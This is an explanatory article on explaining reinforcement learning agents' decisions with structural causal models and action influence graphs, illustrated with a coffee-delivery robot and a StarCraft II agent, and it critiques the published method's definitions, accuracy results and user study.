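# Explaining reinforcement learning decisions with causal models and action influence graphs

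## Reinforcement learning agents, structural causal models and why questions

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to account for the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent may play a strategy game well while the people watching cannot tell why it chose one action over another. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the problem. One line of work draws on the theory of causation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposed the action influence graph, which links the variables of the agent's environment by cause and effect and labels each link with the action that activates it. A program can then trace a path from an action to the reward and put that path into words.

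### What a model-free agent learns

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which is a list of values for named quantities called state variables. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. A transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, and a reward function gives the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The agent tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible in the long run.

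A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward once for every step of delay. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of an inventory manager who makes an expected profit of 0.1 a day forever. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

Most of what follows uses the coffee task as an example. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this task from Boutilier and colleagues (1995). A robot has to bring coffee to a user. The state has six binary variables: the robot's location (L, which is 1 when the robot is where the user is), whether the robot is wet (W), whether it has an umbrella (Umb), whether it is raining (Rn), whether the robot has coffee (C) and whether the user has coffee (Usr). The robot can go, buy coffee, get the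 umbrella or deliver the coffee.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the user gets the coffee and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For a robot that stands in the shop and will buy, walk over and deliver, delivering is worth 1, going is worth 0.9 and buying is worth 0.81. Q-learning, a common algorithm, arrives at such numbers from experience. After every step it corrects its old estimate:

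Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.5 and all initial values at 0, the first delivery raises the value of delivering to 0.5. On the second trip, the value of going rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although going brings no reward. Repeated trips thus raise the values of the actions that lead up to the reward.

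Q-learning is model-free: the agent starts without the transition and reward functions and never explicitly learns them. (A model-based agent has these functions or learns approximations of them, so it can simulate what an action would lead to.) The model-free agent keeps only a set of values. The value 0.81 is enough to act on, but it combines all expected future reward into one number that contains no mention of the coffee or the user. In large problems a neural network computes the values, so there is no table to inspect. A program with nothing but these values could answer "why did you buy coffee?" only by reporting that buying scores 0.81 and fetching the umbrella first scores 0.73, because the detour delays the reward by a step. This answer is true but hardly helps anyone. Madumal and colleagues point out that "why not?" questions are even harder to answer, because they concern events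 that did not happen, and a policy alone provides no way to work out how those events would have gone.

Asking why an agent just bought coffee calls for a local explanation, which accounts for a single choice of action. A global explanation describes the whole policy. Saulières notes that researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy of methods, though this distinction is common, and some methods give both kinds of explanation. For example, if the policy is a small decision tree, the whole tree is a global explanation and the branch that led to an action is a local one. Action influence graphs give local explanations.

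### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes explicit what the model-free agent lacks. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) divides the model's variables into external ones (exogenous, U), whose values come from outside the model, and internal ones (endogenous, V). Each internal variable has one structural equation, a function that computes its value from other variables. The model's graph has an arrow from X to Y wherever the equation for Y depends on X. If the arrows form no loops, any setting of the external variables, called a context, determines every other value, because one can solve the equations in order, causes before effects.

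The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a computer program. The equation X = Y + U sets X to 5 when Y is 3 and U is 2, but it does not imply that forcing X to 7 would change Y. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and one can replace it without changing the others.

In the coffee task rain is external, since nothing the robot does affects it. Location, wetness, umbrella, robot's coffee and user's coffee are internal, because the robot's actions can change them. So U = {Rn} and V = {L, W, Umb, C, Usr}. (*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* has the two symbols the wrong way round at this point.) The paper's example has a single equation:

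Usr = C and L

The user has coffee (Usr) if the robot has coffee (C) and is where the user is (L). The paper prints a plus sign between C and L, but the operator should be "and", since the paper explains that both must be true. In the graph, C and L each have an arrow to Usr.

Two more equations help show what such a model is useful for. The robot gets wet if it rains and it has no umbrella: W = Rn and not Umb. It takes the umbrella when it rains, unless it forgets: Umb = Rn and not Fg, where Fg (forgetting) is a second external variable. Out of ten typical days, it rains on three, and the robot forgets the umbrella on one of those three. The question "How likely is the robot to get wet without an umbrella?" can be read in three ways, and the model gives a different answer for each.

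Someone who only observes will look at the eight days on which the robot carries no umbrella. It gets wet on one of them, so the answer is one in eight. The figure is low because the weather is usually dry when the robot carries no umbrella.

An engineer intervenes by permanently taking away the umbrella. In the model, this intervention replaces the equation for Umb with Umb = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The robot then gets wet every time it rains, which is on three days in ten.

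A counterfactual question is about a particular day. Suppose the robot carried its umbrella and arrived dry. Would it have got wet without the umbrella? To answer this, we first infer the background conditions from what happened. The robot had the umbrella, so it was raining and the robot had not forgotten. We then set Umb to 0 under those same conditions and recompute W. The result is 1, which means the robot would certainly have got wet.

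Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues arrange these activities in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, and place "why?" on the top level with imagining. They also show that seeing which patients recover can be very misleading about what a treatment does. In their example, physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everybody else, and recovery depends on both age and treatment. With the model's one free parameter set to 0.2, nobody on the first treatment recovers, while a quarter of those on the second do. Yet 40% would recover if everyone got the first treatment, compared with 20% if everyone got the second. The better treatment looks worthless in the observed data because physicians give it only to the patients least likely to recover.

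Fitting causal equations to the log of an agent's training runs into the same problem. The agent intervenes only through its actions and just observes how the other variables are related. If something missing from the log affects two of those variables, the fitted equation will include an effect of one on the other that doesn't exist.

### Causes, and explanations for someone

A model that can compute counterfactuals does not determine which facts an explanation should mention. Under the oldest test, a fact is a but-for cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. For example, when the robot has delivered coffee to the user, C = 1 and L = 1 are both but-for causes of the user having coffee, because the user would have none if either were false.

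The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so the bottle would have broken even without her throw. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. Most of the technical difficulty is in specifying which variables to hold fixed and at what values. If the choice is too free, Billy's throw also counts as a cause, since the bottle's breaking does depend on it when Suzy doesn't throw. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows variables to be held only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so if that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives. Her throw is therefore an actual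 cause. Billy's is not, because removing only his throw never saves the bottle, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

The definition also requires that the cause and effect both happened and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. The second requirement keeps "dropping a match and sneezing" from being the cause of a forest fire. It also corrects the coffee example in the distal explanations paper, which gives the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as the actual cause of the user having coffee. Each member passes the test alone, so the pair is not minimal and there are two causes. Halpern proves that but-for causes count as causes under the original definition, its first revision and his own, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which version is used. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one, only that it is useful.

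The pair may have a place in the explanation. The second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008) defines explanation relative to what the asker already knows. Roughly, an explanation is a fact the asker is unsure of that, if true, would be enough to bring about the event in every situation the asker considers possible, again with nothing superfluous. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. If the asker knows about asbestos but not about his job, the job is the explanation. An asker who already knows about the job needs to hear how asbestos fibres lead to cancer, which is part of the causal model.

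Under this definition, a person who knows the equation Usr = C and L and sees the user with a cup needs no explanation, because they can work out that the robot had coffee and was there. If a colleague could also have brought the coffee, those two facts together become an explanation. Neither fact is enough alone, since a robot with coffee in another room doesn't explain the cup. In practice, Madumal and colleagues drop this dependence on the asker's knowledge and assume they have no information about it. This makes explanations far easier to generate, but the explanations sometimes tell people what they have already seen.

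Whether something counts as a cause depends on the model. Halpern and Pearl allow only internal variables to be causes, so if rain is an external variable, it cannot be the cause of a wet robot. A modeller who wants "because it rained" to be a possible answer has to add an internal variable that copies the rain. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a virtue, since it shifts the argument to whether the model is a good one. When the model is used to explain an agent, whoever draws the graph decides in advance which answers are possible.

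### Why, why not, and how to test an answer

The causal methods concentrate on two questions to an agent, "why did you do A?" and "why didn't you do B?". Madumal and colleagues cite Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) as evidence that people ask these explanatory questions most. Judging by its title, that work dealt with context-aware systems, so applying the finding to reinforcement learning agents is an assumption, though a plausible one.

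The other reason comes from research on how people explain things to each other, especially the work of Tim Miller, who co-wrote the causal lens paper. A contrastive explanation answers "why A rather than B?" and cites only what differs between the two. Suppose someone asks the robot why it bought coffee instead of getting the umbrella. Buying coffee changes C, which affects Usr and so the reward, while getting the umbrella changes only whether the robot gets wet, which doesn't affect the reward. The explanation can leave out the fact that the robot was in the shop, because that is true under both actions. Contrasting two actions therefore narrows down which variables to cite, which helps in a graph with dozens of them.

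Earlier methods of explaining agents' decisions did not use causal models. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that Elizalde and colleagues (2007) wrote explanations for people learning to operate a system. An expert chose one relevant variable for each action, and the trainee saw the explanation after picking a wrong action. In 2008 and 2009 the group automated the choice of variable, based on how useful each variable was to the policy in selecting the action. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) considered the long-term effects of the best action and filled in three templates that work in any domain. One template is "action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". For the coffee robot, this would give "buying coffee is likely to increase 'robot has coffee'", which is correct but covers only the first step in the causal chain. Khan and colleagues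 also tried to answer contrastive questions by comparing the values of actions, and van der Waa and colleagues (2018) built contrastive explanations from a more readable version of the decision process. Other researchers worked on global explanations. Hayes and Shah (2017) summarised the policies of robot controllers, and Amir and Amir (2018) selected important moments from an agent's behaviour.

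How good an explanation is depends partly on the person who reads it. Evaluations of the causal methods used two measures from Hoffman and colleagues (2018), who proposed metrics for explainable AI. In task prediction, a participant who has seen the agent and its explanations predicts what the agent will do next. This assumes that explanations help people build a mental model of the agent, and that a better mental model leads to better predictions. A program can take the same test in place of a person, to check whether a causal model is accurate enough to show to people. On the explanation satisfaction scale, participants rate explanations from 1 to 5. Madumal and colleagues report ratings for whether an explanation was understandable, satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete.

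People may like an explanation that teaches them nothing. Asking them to predict the agent's actions is a harder test, but they can pass it with a false account of the agent's reasons if that account implies the same actions as the policy in the situations tested.

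## The action influence model, worked through on a StarCraft II agent

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train an army and attack each other in real time, with only part of the map in view. Madumal and colleagues reduce a one-against-one match to nine state variables and four actions, and use the agent that plays it as their main example. In their method, a person first draws a graph of causes and effects, a program fits the graph's equations while the agent trains, and the program then answers questions by tracing paths through the graph.

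### The graph

The agent can build a supply depot, build a barracks, train an offensive unit or attack. Barracks produce soldiers, and supply depots raise the limit on how many units a player can have. Each of the four actions consists of smaller steps. Building a barracks, for example, involves selecting a worker, a building type and a position.

The table lists the arrows. Each one applies only when the agent takes the action on its label.

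| Action (label on the arrow) | Causes | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | Number of workers (W) | Number of supply depots (S) |
| Build barracks | Number of workers (W) | Number of barracks (B) |
| Train offensive unit | Supply depots (S), barracks (B) | Number of the agent's own units (A_n) |
| Attack | Own units (A_n), their health (A_h), their location (A_l), enemy location (E_l) | Destroyed units (D_u), destroyed buildings (D_b) |

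Madumal and colleagues state the causes of supply depots and of training. The drawing has eight arrows labelled "attack", which fits four causes that each have one arrow to each of two effects. Workers are presumably the cause of new barracks, since they construct buildings.

The graph limits the answers the program can give. Buildings cost minerals in StarCraft II, so a human player might say that there was no barracks because they didn't have enough minerals. None of the nine variables records minerals, so the program can never give this answer. The agent can also lose its own units in an attack, but the arrows for attacking lead only to the enemy's losses, so the program can't answer "why didn't you attack?" by citing the soldiers the agent would have lost.

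### One equation for each variable and action

An ordinary structural causal model has one equation per internal variable. This doesn't suit the number of the agent's own units, which depends on depots and barracks when the agent trains a unit but not when it puts up a building. An action influence model therefore has a separate equation for each action that affects a variable. For training, it is

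A_n = F(S, B), if the action is "train offensive unit"

The formal definition assigns an equation to each set of actions that affects a variable, but in the StarCraft example every set contains a single action.

Reward variables are the variables with no outgoing arrows, here D_u and D_b. This definition lets the program identify the agent's goals from the graph, but it can misidentify them. For example, the graph ignores the agent's losses. If someone added a variable for them, with arrows leading into it from the attack but none leading out, the definition would count losing units as one of the agent's goals.

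To answer a question about a particular moment, the program sets all state variables to their values at that moment. Madumal and colleagues call this the actual instantiation. The program then doesn't need the external variables to compute anything.

In the coffee task, the equation Usr = C and L relates variables at a single moment, while the StarCraft equations use values from one step to predict a value at the next. In the game, training a soldier adds one to A_n, the number of soldiers the agent already has. The training equation leaves out that number because a variable can't be one of its own causes in a graph without loops, so it has to predict the size of the army from depots and barracks alone.

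The equation for supply depots has the same limitation, since its only input is the number of workers. If an agent with 12 workers builds a depot, the equation predicts the same total whether the agent had one depot before or five. It can't add the new depot to the current number, so at best it gives the number of depots that usually goes with 12 workers. This matters for the barracks question below.

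### Fitting the equations

Madumal and colleagues assume someone supplies the graph. They argue that writing down which variables affect which is much easier than learning how the whole environment works. They add that the assumed directions can be tested against the data, but they report no such test. In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), a short account of his thesis, Madumal says that people can't always supply the graph, especially for fully autonomous systems, and lists approximating it as future work.

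The graph determines the inputs of each equation, so fitting the equations is a regression problem. At each step of training, the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws small random batches from this store, a technique called experience replay, and uses each stored step to update only the equations for the action the agent took. If the agent built a supply depot in that step, the program updates only the equation that predicts S from W. Any regression method can fit the equations, and Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

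Here is one update with invented numbers. Suppose the training equation is currently

A_n = 6 + 6S + 5B

The program samples a step in which the agent had one supply depot and two barracks, trained a unit and ended up with 23 units. The equation predicts 6 + 6 + 10 = 22, which is 1 too low. Linear regression by gradient descent adds the product of the learning rate, the error and each coefficient's input to that coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the constant rises from 6 to 6.1, the coefficient of S from 6 to 6.1 and the coefficient of B from 5 to 5.2. The prediction for the same step is now 6.1 + 6.1 + 10.4 = 22.6. The equations for building and attacking haven't changed.

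The program learns only the relationships in the graph, and only well enough to explain individual decisions, which is less than a model-based agent would need. Two problems remain even if the fit is good.

One limitation is that the equations are linear, so every supply depot adds the same number of units. In the game, the number of supply depots limits the size of the army, so an extra depot helps a lot when the agent has reached the limit and does nothing when its army is far below it. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that linearity is a strong assumption for StarCraft II, and they connect it to the small number of variables.

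The other problem is the missing common cause described earlier, which here could be time. Workers and depots both usually increase during a match, so a regression of depots on workers will find a strong relationship even if an extra worker never leads to an extra depot. The equation may still predict well in ordinary matches, but it would poorly predict the effect of giving the agent ten more workers at the start.

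### Answering "why did you build a supply depot?"

Suppose the agent has one supply depot and 22 units, has destroyed 10 enemy units and seven enemy buildings, and chooses to build another depot. To explain this choice, the program starts at the head variable, which is the variable the action changes, in this case S. It then runs a depth-first search, following one path to its end before going back to try the next branch. From S it goes to A_n and then to D_u, where the path ends. It then returns to A_n and takes the other arrow, to D_b.

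The complete explanation consists of the variables on these paths with their current values:

- head variable: S = 1
- intermediate variable: A_n = 22
- reward variables: D_u = 10 and D_b = 7

In words, supply depots allow the agent to have more units, and more units allow it to destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. The path combines arrows with different labels. Depots affect the number of units only when the agent trains, and units affect the damage only when it attacks. The explanation therefore assumes that the agent will later train and attack, but it mentions neither action. (The follow-up work on distal explanations adds a later action to the answer.)

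In a large graph, a complete explanation could include dozens of variables. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the head variable, the reward variables and the variables immediately before the reward variables. For the supply depot, this leaves nothing out, because A_n is the only variable between S and the reward variables.

Suppose the agent had a fifth action, training a worker, which increased W. The complete explanation would run from workers through depots and barracks to units and then to the damage. The minimally complete explanation would leave out the depots and barracks, so someone new to the game would learn that workers lead to an army but not how.

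Explanations are very short for actions closer to the goal. If the agent trains a unit, A_n is both the head variable and the variable before the reward variables. If it attacks, the head variables are the reward variables, so the answer to "why did you attack?" is only that the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues base their choice of what to keep on psychology, citing McClure and Hilton (1997) as showing that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. An agent's goal is its reward, but a reward is only a number, so they use the variables just before it to express the goal in terms people understand. They also include the head variable because a distant goal alone doesn't give the immediate reason for the action.

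The psychological support looks weaker than this suggests. McClure and Hilton's article is subtitled "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", which implies a more qualified finding. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* cites the same article for the milder claim that an explanation should refer to goals in some form. The definition is compatible with both views, since the explanation mentions the goal and also the supply depot, which is a precondition for a larger army. The argument that rewards are mere numbers doesn't fit the StarCraft graph very well, because its reward variables are destroyed units and destroyed buildings, which people understand without A_n.

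Madumal and colleagues describe their rule as simple and say that others are possible, such as one that accounts for what the asker already knows. Madumal planned to work on this by adjusting the graph's level of detail to the asker's knowledge.

### Answering "why not build barracks?"

Now someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The program traces one chain for the action the agent took, from S to A_n and on to D_u and D_b, and one for the alternative, from B to A_n and on to D_u and D_b. It then compares the actual state with a counterfactual instantiation, which is a second set of values for the variables. Madumal and colleagues give these numbers:

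| | W | S | B | A_n | D_u | D_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs, so the contrastive explanation consists of S = 1, S = 3 and the reward variables D_u = 10 and D_b = 7. A simple template turns these values into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to have more destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

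The answer is easy to follow, and a StarCraft player might well accept it. But the definitions in the paper don't produce it.

### Where S = 3 comes from

In the counterfactual instantiation, variables that come before the alternative action keep their current values. The program computes the variables that come after it by forward simulation, applying the structural equations one after another along the chain.

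If the alternative is building a barracks, W stays at 12 because it comes before the action. The program should recompute the variables that come after the action, which are B, A_n, D_u and D_b. One would expect B to rise to 3, since the agent would have built another barracks. But in the published example B stays at 2, and the three variables that depend on it don't change either. Only S changes, and it isn't on the barracks chain. The preprint and the published version have the same definition and numbers.

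Madumal and colleagues hint at how to interpret S = 3. They write that the explanation requires the "optimal/maximum value" of S at the given time, and they informally describe the counterfactual instantiation as the optimal conditions for choosing the alternative action. On this reading, the agent would have built a barracks in the counterfactual state because it already had three supply depots, so the answer to the question is that it actually has only one.

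This makes sense of the example, but it doesn't match the informal description. Forward simulation calculates what building a barracks would lead to, while the informal description is about when the agent would build one, which depends on its policy. The structural equations describe the environment and contain no information about the policy, a gap that the work on distal explanations is meant to fill. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also restates the definition of the counterfactual instantiation without forward simulation.

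The number could also have come from the equation for supply depots. If this equation predicts three depots for an agent with 12 workers, then an agent with one depot is two short, and building a depot looks like the obvious action. Madumal and colleagues predict the agent's next action in a similar way, by finding the equation whose prediction differs most from the current value and picking the action that belongs to it. This is a guess at what the program did, which the paper doesn't specify. If the guess is right, "optimal" is too strong a word. The equation is fitted to steps from the agent's training, including its early mistakes, so it gives the number of depots that was typical when the agent had 12 workers and built a depot.

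### Which differences to mention

The formula for the contrast also has a problem. Madumal and colleagues take the difference condition, the rule that only differences should be mentioned, from Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which adapted it from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

Miller illustrates contrastive explanation with a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. Bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. If someone asks why the program classified a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the answer should mention only the stinger and the wings. Formally, the explanation is a pair of sets of assignments to the same variables, such as "four wings" and "two wings", and the two sets must have no assignment in common.

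The formula in Madumal and colleagues' paper requires the intersection to be non-empty, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the next sentence says the opposite. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, state clearly that Miller's condition requires the two values to differ for every variable in the explanation. They criticise other parts of his definition. For example, if either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, the older Halpern-Pearl account of explanation on which Miller builds gives no explanation to someone who considers every combination of events possible, including no fire. Miller's definition inherits problems of this kind, which come from the conditions on what the asker knows. Madumal and colleagues leave those conditions out.

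Correcting the sign doesn't rescue the barracks example. With the published numbers, the explanation for the supply depot contains S = 1, A_n = 22, D_u = 10 and D_b = 7, and the one for the barracks contains B = 2, A_n = 22, D_u = 10 and D_b = 7. The possible readings give the following results:

- With the formula as printed, the two explanations already overlap in three assignments. The condition is met without removing anything, so the answer would include variables that are the same in both cases.
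- With an empty intersection, S = 1 and B = 2 remain. This compares the number of depots with the number of barracks, which tells the asker very little.
- With Miller's additional requirement that both sides use the same variables, nothing remains, since the two explanations share only A_n, D_u and D_b and these have identical values.

None of them produces the contrast between S = 1 and S = 3, because S = 3 isn't part of the explanation for the barracks. The example works only if the program ignores the chains and compares the two complete lists of values.

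Another, more basic difference from Miller's account is that no equation in an action influence model determines which action the agent takes, because actions are labels on arrows. In Miller's example, the classification is a variable in the causal model, so one can ask what caused the program to output "bee". Madumal and colleagues compare the effects of the two actions, whereas Miller compares the causes of two outcomes. Comparing effects is a natural substitute when an agent pursues a goal, but it explains the choice only if the agent chose the action to bring about those effects.

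### What a consistent version would look like

The invented equation from before, A_n = 6 + 6S + 5B, shows what the method would give if the program followed the definition of forward simulation. With one supply depot and two barracks, it gives the current 22 units. Suppose the other equations predict three barracks if the agent builds a barracks and three supply depots if it builds a supply depot.

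If the agent builds a barracks and then trains, the equation predicts 6 + 6 + 15 = 27 units. The definition compares this with the 22 units the agent has in the actual state. The comparison favours the barracks, which is the opposite of what is needed to explain why the agent didn't build one. It is also unfair because it compares the present with a simulated future, so almost any useful alternative would look better than doing nothing.

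For a fair comparison, the program would also have to simulate building the supply depot. Three depots and two barracks give 6 + 18 + 10 = 34 units. The comparison is then between 34 units and 27, and the program could answer that building a supply depot leads to a larger army than building a barracks, which helps to destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. This answer satisfies the difference condition because it compares two different values of the same variable. It also depends on the alternative in question, whereas the published answer contains nothing specific to barracks and would serve equally well for "why didn't you train a unit?" or "why didn't you attack?".

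However, the fair comparison depends more on the accuracy of the equations. If the regression overestimates the effect of depots, the program will give a confident but false reason, whereas an explanation that only names the variables on the chain doesn't depend on the coefficients. The equations may also predict a better outcome for the alternative. The program would then have to report that, by its own model, the agent made the worse choice, but the definitions don't include such an answer.

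Because of the slips, anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would have to decide how to compute the counterfactual values. The slips matter less for the experiment with human participants, who read explanations that the program had generated in advance.

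## How action influence models were tested on agents and on people

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the model was accurate enough to use with people by having a program use the fitted equations to predict what trained agents would do next in six environments. Then 120 people watched a StarCraft II agent, most of them with explanations, and tried to predict its actions.

### Predicting actions from the equations

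To predict the agent's next action, the program goes through four steps:

1. It reads the current values of the state variables.
2. It uses each equation to predict the next value of that equation's variable.
3. It takes the absolute difference between the predicted value and the current one.
4. It finds the equation with the largest difference and predicts the action that belongs to it.

The state in the barracks question has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units. Suppose the equations predict three depots, three barracks, 22 units, one more destroyed enemy unit and no more destroyed buildings. The differences are 2 for building a depot, 1 for building a barracks, 0 for training, and, for attacking, 1 in destroyed units and 0 in destroyed buildings. The program therefore predicts that the agent will build a supply depot.

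Madumal and colleagues base the rule on the assumption that the agent will try to follow the optimal policy, and so will take the action that does most to correct the current situation. They call this an approximation. The program never uses the agent's actual policy or action values, so if an agent had a habit of attacking with too few soldiers, the program could detect it only indirectly, through its effect on the training data.

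Because the rule uses absolute differences, it oddly treats a surplus the same as a shortage. With five depots and the same 12 workers, the depot equation would still predict three, so the difference would again be 2 and the program would again predict another depot. The published algorithm also compares raw differences, so a small error of three soldiers in an army of 22 outweighs a shortage of two depots. Madumal and colleagues don't mention rescaling the variables.

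A more serious problem is that improving the equations could make the predictions worse. An equation that correctly predicted the effect of building a depot would always give one more depot than the agent has now, whether or not the agent needed it, and the same goes for barracks and soldiers. Three of the differences would always be 1, so the program would have no basis for choosing among those actions. The rule can work only if the equations predict typical totals instead. A high score therefore isn't good evidence that the equations capture what actions do, which is necessary for simulating answers to why-not questions.

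### Accuracy in six environments

Besides StarCraft II, Madumal and colleagues used five standard benchmarks, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart (Cartpole), drives a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), picks up and drops off a passenger (Taxi), lands a spacecraft (LunarLander) or makes a two-legged robot walk (BipedalWalker). They trained each agent with a different algorithm and fitted the equations in three ways. The table gives the percentage of actions the program predicted correctly, averaged over 100 episodes after training. The guessing column is one divided by the number of actions.

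| Environment | State variables | Actions | Guessing | Linear regression | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 | 50% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 33% | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 17% | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 25% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 25% (see below) | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
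| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 25% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

The program beat random guessing in every test, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Madumal and colleagues don't report a most-frequent-action baseline, the score a program would get by always predicting the agent's most common action. The 94.7% score in StarCraft would be a modest improvement if the agent spent 90% of its steps attacking, because always answering "attack" would then be right 90% of the time without any causal model. It would be excellent if the agent used its four actions equally often. Madumal and colleagues attribute the StarCraft result to the game's clear causal structure. They may be right, but without the frequencies of the four actions, we can't rule out that the score is high mainly because the agent usually took the same action.

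The Cartpole result is probably more convincing, although its score is lower. Keeping a pole upright takes roughly as many left pushes as right pushes, so always predicting the same push should score only about 50%.

The figure for BipedalWalker is hard to interpret because the robot's actions are continuous motor settings rather than a list of four options, and Madumal and colleagues don't explain what counted as a correct prediction. They acknowledge that their model can't handle continuous actions accurately. They consider the other five results good, though in MountainCar, Taxi and LunarLander even the best equations got more than a quarter of the actions wrong. They didn't set a threshold in advance for sufficient accuracy, or report how much the scores would vary if they trained the agents again.

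Neural networks improved little on linear regression. They scored 3.7 percentage points higher in LunarLander and 2.2 points higher in Cartpole, but lower in StarCraft II. They also took longer to fit, at 3.33 seconds for StarCraft II compared with 0.144 seconds for linear regression. Madumal and colleagues conclude that linear regression is adequate in most cases. Even with the slower method, fitting the equations adds almost nothing to the time needed to train a StarCraft II agent.

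### The study with 120 people

Testing on people was unusual at the time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) surveyed thirteen methods and found that only five, including the action influence model, had been evaluated for how satisfying or useful they were to non-experts.

Madumal and colleagues recruited their participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The session took about 40 minutes and paid $8.50. Participants rated their experience with StarCraft II at 2.02 out of 5 on average, so most of them were not regular players. The researchers divided them evenly into four groups of 30:

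- The abstract causal group got explanations from the action influence graph with its four actions.
- The detailed causal group got explanations from a larger graph that also included the smaller steps within each action.
- The relevant-variable group got explanations from Khan, Poupart and Black's template, which name only a variable that the action is likely to increase.
- The last group watched the same kind of video without explanations.

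Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions from five clips, and only those who passed a check could continue. They then watched five 15-second clips from a 22-minute recording of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. After each clip, they could ask as many questions as they liked by choosing "why" or "why not" and an action. Each answer was a text prepared in advance, shown with a picture. The picture was the relevant part of the action influence graph for the causal groups and a graph of states and actions for the relevant-variable group. Participants rated the explanations after every clip.

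Participants then completed eight prediction tasks. In each, they watched a new 10-second clip and predicted what the agent would do next. In four tasks, a causal chain from the earlier clips explained the behaviour, but with different numbers. In the other four, the behaviour was new, but participants could work it out by combining chains they had seen. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so the maximum was 16. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the agent. Madumal and colleagues excluded participants who rushed through the explanations or gave gibberish reasons for their predictions, but they don't report how many.

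### Prediction scores

The table shows the mean scores and the p-values for the comparisons with the two baselines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of explanation had no effect, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The p-values include a correction for comparing several pairs of groups.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation | p-value against relevant-variable |
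|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 0.930 | – |
| No explanation | 8.53 | – | 0.930 |

The paper's running text reverses the table's two significant p-values, giving 0.006 for the comparison with relevant-variable explanations. The table must be right, because there the larger difference has the smaller p-value. A second analysis in the paper agrees with the table.

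Madumal and colleagues ran that second analysis because someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8 points, almost as many as the group without explanations averaged. When they gave "I don't know" 0 points, the means hardly changed (10.90, 10.10, 8.93 and 8.47). Participants given abstract causal explanations still scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.005) or relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.035). The differences between the two sets of means suggest that participants chose "I don't know" fewer than ten times in 960 predictions.

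Halving the score therefore gives roughly the number of correct predictions. People got about 5.5 of the eight tasks right with abstract causal explanations, compared with 4.3 without explanations. This gain is useful, but its size is uncertain, since the interval around the 2.4-point difference runs from 0.5 to 4.3. For relevant-variable explanations the interval runs from 0.1 to 3.8, so that comparison only just reached significance.

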